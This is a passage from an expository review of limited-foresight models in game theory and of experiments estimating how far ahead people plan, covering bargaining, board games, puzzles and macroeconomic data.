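Players who look one step ahead cooperate until the last round. A player who looks three steps ahead gains against them by defecting one round earlier. But when two three-step players meet, each knows the other will defect at the end, so by backward induction they both defect in all three rounds. Three-step players therefore do better than one-step players when they are rare and worse when they are common, and the two types do equally well when three-step players make up a third of the population.

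The three-step players' ability to tell whom they face is important here. If they lacked it and always waited until the second-last round to defect, two of them playing each other would get 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 each. A one-step player gets only 5 against them, so one-step players would die out.

Heller's result is more general because players can also choose other levels of foresight. If each player's chance of observing the other's foresight is not too close to 0 or 1, a mixture of one-step and three-step players is evolutionarily stable, meaning that no small group of newcomers can displace it. This mixture is also the only stable outcome in which players cooperate early in the game.

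### Rubinstein's complaint

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, quoted by Turrini, complained that existing models "fall short of capturing the spirit of limited-foresight reasoning". One way to test this complaint is to compare what the models assume about how accurate forecasts are.

| Model | What a player forecasts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grossi and Turrini | Moves by others who see what it sees | May be wrong |
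| Jehiel | Everyone's next n moves | Always correct |
| Turrini | What others see and think others see | May be wrong |
| Rampal | How likely each level of foresight is | Correct probabilities in the stricter version |
| Islah and Light | Economic conditions for N periods | Consistent with everyone's current plans |

In *Limited Foresight*, Lilico (2003) discusses an objection by Rubinstein to modelling players as if they believed the game ended at their horizon. In equilibrium, such a player can be wrong about its own later moves while its opponents predict them correctly. Lilico accepts this objection and would use the approach mainly for single agents who are unaware of their limited foresight.

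Rubinstein's other objection is that Jehiel's players treat their own later moves as given, although they control them. Lilico answers that Jehiel's equilibrium is formally equivalent to one in which players choose all their moves up to the horizon but reject any plan they would later abandon. But players then have to know which plans they would abandon, and they may lose by rejecting them. The grower who planted an orchard intending to clear it did best by abandoning that plan. Lilico therefore proposes a refinement in which players control their moves as far ahead as they can, and take them as given only beyond the point where their plans would start to break down.

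Neither reply makes Jehiel's equilibrium a good description of someone facing a new problem, because its players know what will happen next from having seen it many times. That assumption is reasonable for a firm that sets prices against the same rival every month, but most chess positions never recur, so a chess player has to work out the next moves.

Turrini's players work them out from their own limited and possibly mistaken views, which comes closer to what Rubinstein asked for. But Turrini does not explain where the players' beliefs come from or how a surprising move should change them. Rampal's players revise their beliefs, but the far-sighted ones need to assign a probability to each level of foresight and then solve the whole game.

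A person with limited foresight also has to decide how far ahead to look. Lilico models this decision by counting the steps in a reasoning procedure and applying a penalty for each. In a problem with two stages and two actions at each, solving it completely stops being worthwhile once the penalty per step reaches 1/128 of what the agent could lose by not looking ahead. In Jehiel's, Turrini's and Rampal's models, the modeller fixes how far ahead players see, so players don't make this decision.

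## How far ahead do people look?

Estimates range from one move ahead, for people playing a board game for the first time, to between four and six, for people who have played it many times. Researchers have to infer these numbers because they can't observe a plan. The usual method, which Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues explain in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (2026), is to build models of how people might plan and compare each model's predictions with the choices people make. Some researchers also record what people look at before they choose.

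### Inferring a horizon from choices

We can tell three horizons apart by comparing the original grower's problem with the version in which the government subsidizes orchards and forbids clearing them.

| Horizon | Choice in the original | Choice with the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| One year | Grain | Orchard |
| Two years | Grain | Grain |
| Three years | Orchard | Orchard |

A grower who plants grain in the original problem and an orchard in the version with the subsidy seems to look one year ahead. Because people make mistakes, researchers work with probabilities. If growers fail to make their own best choice 10 per cent of the time, the probability of this pair of choices is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for a grower who looks one year ahead and 0.09 for each of the other types. More choice problems make the estimate more reliable.

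The table assumes that growers give no value to anything beyond their horizon. But a one-year grower who has learned that a grain field is worth 6 and a young orchard 11 will plant the orchard both times, like a three-year grower. To tell them apart, a researcher could return to the original problem and announce that the fruit will bring 8 instead of 12. The three-year grower would work out that the orchard is now worth 7 and switch to grain. The one-year grower would keep planting orchards until they learned the new value from experience.

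An agent that does not plan at all can also make errors that look like failures of planning. In the Tower of London puzzle, which psychologists use to test planning, people move balls between pegs to match a target arrangement. *No Plan, Yet Human* (2026) uses a robot controller called AICON to predict where people fail. AICON never plans ahead and takes whatever action improves its situation fastest at each moment. According to *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (2026), a tutorial on AICON, a comparison with healthy people and patients with Parkinson's disease confirmed AICON's similarity to humans. People's errors on the puzzle are therefore weak evidence of how far ahead they look, though this doesn't show that they solve it without planning.

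### Which rounds bargainers looked at

Johnson and colleagues recorded what people looked at during a three-round bargaining game. The first player proposes how to divide a sum of money. If the second player refuses, they propose how to divide a smaller sum. If the first player refuses that, they make a final proposal for an even smaller sum.

Suppose the sums are $5, $2.50 and $1.25, and a final refusal leaves both players with nothing. In the last round, the first player could keep almost all of the $1.25. In the second round, the second player would therefore have to offer $1.25 and would keep the other $1.25. So the first player needs to offer only $1.25 at the start.

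Players with a shorter horizon would make different offers. A player who treated the first round as the last would offer almost nothing. One who considered only the first two rounds would offer $2.50, because the other player could claim the whole $2.50 available in the second. But $2.50 is also an equal split, so that offer alone does not show whether a player is short-sighted or wants to be fair.

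Johnson and colleagues separated the two by having some people bargain with "robots", computer players known to follow backward induction. They also changed the partners and the sums from game to game to limit learning, as *Introduction to Experimental Game Theory* explains.

| Other player | Average first offer |
|---|---|
| A person | $2.11 |
| A robot | $1.84 |
| A robot, after instruction in backward induction | $1.22 |

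In a bargaining experiment by Johnson and colleagues, offers to people were 86 cents above the equilibrium. Replacing the person with a robot, to whom nobody needs to be fair, reduced this gap by 27 cents, and instruction removed the rest. The researchers concluded that most of the gap came from limited computation and some from fairness.

The records of what players looked at support this conclusion. Without instruction, players failed partly because they did not look at the sums in the order that backward induction requires, or for long enough. The failure was easy to correct, so a three-round game was not beyond their abilities.

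### Failing to predict one's own choices

A person can look at every outcome and still plan badly. In *How Far Ahead Do People Plan?*, Hey and Knoll (2006) tested 92 people on a decision tree in which three choices alternated with three random moves, each equally likely to go left or right. The tree had 64 endings, and people could click on any of them to see its prize. Each person went through the tree four times and received the prize from one attempt, chosen at random.

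Hey and Knoll arranged the prizes so that a person's path would show how far ahead they planned. People who worked out both of their later choices would start in one direction, while people who worked out neither would start in the other, because they would count prizes they would never go on to choose. The grower who averaged over random continuations made a similar mistake by giving weight to clearing the orchard. These predictions hold for anyone who prefers more money to less, whatever their attitude to risk.

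In one study, an estimated 58.2 per cent of people planned to the end, 41.7 per cent did not plan at all, and almost nobody planned just one choice ahead. Not planning here means failing to predict one's own later choices, even if one has seen all the prizes. *Are People in Groups More Farsighted than Individuals?* (Bone, Hey and Suckling, 2005) describes an earlier experiment that pointed the same way.

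The finding that nobody plans just one choice ahead is less certain than the other two figures. In one of the experiment's two versions, one-step planners would have behaved exactly like full planners. In the other, 26 of the 184 attempts followed exactly the path a one-step planner would take. Hey and Knoll treat these as slips, but their model then requires an error rate of 29 per cent at the second choice, compared with about 10 per cent at the first and third, so some of the slips may have been one-step plans. Hey and Knoll also concluded that planners carry out their plans more reliably than non-planners, but their preferred model gives both groups the same error rates.

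### Stopping at a large loss

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) found in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* that people look less far along some paths than others. Their 46 participants moved between six boxes on a screen, with two possible moves from each box. Every move won or cost a fixed amount. After learning the layout, participants had to find the most profitable sequence of two to eight moves, out of as many as 256. On half the trials, they had to enter their last two to four moves together, which required them to plan.

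The researchers compared models in which people might stop exploring a path after any move. A move's value is then

payoff now + (1 − chance of stopping) × value of the best continuation.

Suppose one path loses 70 and then wins 140, while another wins 20 twice. The numbers below show how four planners would value them.

| Planner | Lose 70, win 140 | Win 20, win 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at everything | 70 | 40 |
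| Looks at everything, counts losses 1.4 times | 42 | 40 |
| Stops 20% of the time after any move | 42 | 36 |
| Stops 50% of the time after a large loss, 20% otherwise | 0 | 36 |

Only the last planner chooses the worse path. Huys and colleagues found that people behaved like this planner. A model with full look-ahead matched 77 per cent of their choices. The best model included extra stopping after large losses and matched 91 per cent. For 40 of the 46 people, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than after other moves. People weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but the extra stopping remained after the researchers allowed for this.

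The large loss was 140 for one group, 100 for another and 70 for the third. With a loss of 140, there was always an equally good path that avoided it, so people could ignore what came after it without doing worse. Ignoring what came after the loss hurt results most when the loss was 70. The estimated tendency to stop looking ahead at a large loss was nevertheless the same in all three groups, so the researchers call it a reflex. It was stronger in people with more symptoms of low mood, although all the participants were healthy.

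These results count against models in which people see the same number of steps ahead along every path, such as Woodford's and Islah and Light's. Grossi and Turrini's definition of sight allows the number to differ between paths. If people decide afresh at each move whether to stop looking ahead, they may also no longer see a position that they saw one move earlier. Liu's preference-sight trees don't allow this.

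Participants also misjudged positions that they could see. One box cost 20 to reach and usually led to a win of 140 on the following move. With only one move left, they could no longer collect that win, and the alternative paid 20. People still moved to the box about 40 per cent of the time. They seem to have valued it by what it had usually been worth, as Woodford's households value their wealth. But when Huys and colleagues had their model use such learned averages, instead of zero, to value the positions where a search stopped, it fitted no better. Experience therefore attracted people to certain positions, but it is not clear that they used learned averages to value the positions where their planning stopped.

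### Practice, attention and depth

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, measured the effect of experience in a game simpler than chess, because researchers have found it hard to model the moves of individual chess players. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, far too many to search completely.

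Their model evaluates a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row with a gap, and then searches the most promising lines of play. It drops lines that look bad, makes random errors and sometimes misses a pattern. The researchers adjusted these features until the model's moves resembled a particular person's. They defined that person's planning depth as the length of the best line in the model's search tree.

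In games that 40 people played against each other, the model correctly predicted 41 per cent of the moves it had not been fitted to. It also predicted, less precisely, how long people thought. In a separate experiment with ten people, the squares that the model searched overlapped with those that people looked at. Thinking times and gaze are useful evidence because two planners who look different distances ahead can make the same moves.

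Another 30 people played over five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, which is used in chess. On the usual version of that scale, a player with a 90-point advantage wins about 63 per cent of the available game points. The researchers attributed more of the improvement to overlooking fewer patterns (46 points) than to deeper planning (36 points). The players' evaluations of patterns became slightly worse.

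Among 1,000 people who played the game on their phones, depth and attention also improved over the first 100 games. Their evaluations started out worse than those of the laboratory players, and these improved too. Practice can thus improve both sight and edge values, and which improves more depends on where people start.

Deeper search did not always lead to better play. Another 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They searched an estimated 0.6 moves deeper with 20 seconds than with 5, but played no better. The model suggests that they also overlooked more patterns when they had more time, which cancelled out the benefit of searching deeper.

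The changes in depth are more reliable than the depth itself. The model usually estimated a depth of four to six moves, more than players reported. Van Opheusden and colleagues point out that errors build up along each line in the model, so only the first few moves amount to a definite plan. The model also often keeps searching after its decision has stopped changing, and a version that stops sooner gives lower depths. Researchers cannot tell from choices alone when a person stopped searching. Estimates for chess vary even more widely. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) cites classic studies in which top players looked 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead on average, and another in which grandmasters looked 13.8 moves ahead.

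### One move ahead in a new game

People seem to look far fewer moves ahead in a game they have never played. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 302 people play each other at tic-tac-toe and five new games from a set of 40. The new games resembled tic-tac-toe but had different boards and rules, and each person played each game only once.

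The researchers compared three models of how people chose their moves. The first looks one move ahead and scores the resulting position by how much the move helps the player complete a line and how much it blocks the opponent. The second searches about five moves deep with a more refined evaluation, and the third moves at random. The one-move model accounted for the largest share of moves in 37 of the 41 games, and for more than half of the moves of 243 players.

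This comparison alone does not isolate the effect of depth, because the deeper model also evaluates positions differently. In a separate test that does isolate it, Collins and colleagues asked 238 people to judge, before playing, how likely each side was to win. Changing only the model's depth of search made it match these judgements less well. The judgements were still reasonable. In the 78 games for which the researchers could calculate the result of perfect play, that result explained 62 per cent of the variation in people's answers. A general sense of what helps to complete a line gives fairly good edge values in games of this kind, so players can manage with very little search.

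The one-move model was least successful in unusual games, such as those in which completing a line loses. Towards the end of a game, deeper models fitted about as well as the one-move model. Fewer moves remain by then, so looking further ahead takes less effort. Players in Rampal's experiments likewise made most of their mistakes while many items were left.

### Matching depth to the problem

A single number cannot describe people's foresight if they choose how far to look. Eluchans and colleagues tested whether they do, using 90 puzzles on a phone. In each, the player had 60 seconds to trace a path through all the gems on a grid without visiting any point twice. Players could solve some puzzles by always going to the nearest gem. In others, this led to a dead end, and they had to plan a route through as many as eight gems at once.

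The researchers wrote eight versions of a planning program, looking from one to eight gems ahead, and gave them the same puzzles as the players. They then compared how many gems people and programs collected before getting stuck or turning back. Among the 65 people who tried at least 80 puzzles, the best match was usually the program that looked the fewest gems ahead while still being able to solve the puzzle, so people usually looked more than one gem ahead only when the puzzle required it.

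People's choices were less regular in the harder puzzles, and programs that sometimes moved at random fitted those choices better. With random moves allowed, however, a program that always looked eight gems ahead matched people about as well as one that adapted its depth. The adaptive program still matched people better than programs with any other fixed depth.

Eluchans and colleagues suggest two ways people might decide how far to look before they have solved the puzzle. They might judge its difficulty at a glance, or look one gem ahead, then two, and so on until they find a route that works. The second method is close to Simon's satisficing and doesn't require knowing the right depth in advance, but it works only if the person can tell that a short plan is inadequate. A dead end in the puzzle is easy to recognize, but the grower with a two-year horizon gets no such warning, because planting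 grain looks like a good plan.

Chess players also think for longer about positions where a deeper search would improve their choice more. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an analysis of 12.5 million online games that found this pattern, using a chess program to estimate the benefit of deeper search in each position. The pattern was more consistent among stronger players. Thinking time is only an indirect measure of how far ahead players look, but the result is hard to reconcile with a fixed amount of planning per move.

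People are selective about what they look at as well as how far ahead they look. In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026), participants planned a route across a grid and could reveal as many of its hidden obstacles as they needed by moving the mouse over them. The paper explains their choices of which obstacles to reveal using a model in which people add objects to their mental picture only when they need them for planning.

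Evidence from tasks that unfold in real time is more tentative. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) uses people's behaviour in two simulated road tasks to infer their goals and how far ahead they plan. A model whose planning depth varied with the situation reproduced people's behaviour better than one with an unlimited horizon, and the inferred depths correlated with separate psychological measures. On the highway task, however, repeated runs of the method gave only weakly consistent estimates of when planning depth changed.

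A fixed horizon therefore describes how far a person looks ahead in a single task under constant conditions better than it describes that person's foresight in general. Grossi and Turrini let sight differ between positions, but a player in their model sees the same amount from a given position whether there are 5 seconds to think or 20. A more realistic model would make sight depend on the time available and on what the player expects to gain by looking further.

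### Planning horizons in economic data

Because economists cannot watch households plan, they can instead estimate which planning horizon best explains how the whole economy moves. Gust, Herbst and López-Salido (2022), in *Short-Term Planning, Monetary Policy, and Macroeconomic Persistence*, used American data from 1966 to 2007 to estimate a model in which households and firms plan over a limited period, as in Woodford's work.

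The model fitted the data better than versions with rational expectations and other models of imperfectly rational behaviour. Its main advantage is that it explains persistence, the tendency of changes in inflation and output to fade slowly, without two assumptions that economists often make to explain it, that people form spending habits or that firms automatically raise prices in line with past inflation. In the limited-horizon model, people's edge values reflect past experience, so old conditions continue to affect their decisions.

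This supports the combination of limited planning and edge values that people learn from experience. It is weaker evidence about the horizon alone, because persistence also depends on how quickly people revise those values. A good fit to national totals also does not show that any particular household plans this way. The horizon in such a model is measured in calendar time, so it cannot be compared directly with a number of moves in a board game. In *Optimal monetary policy with uncertain private sector foresight* (2025), Gust and colleagues later studied what a central bank should do when it is unsure how far ahead households and firms look.
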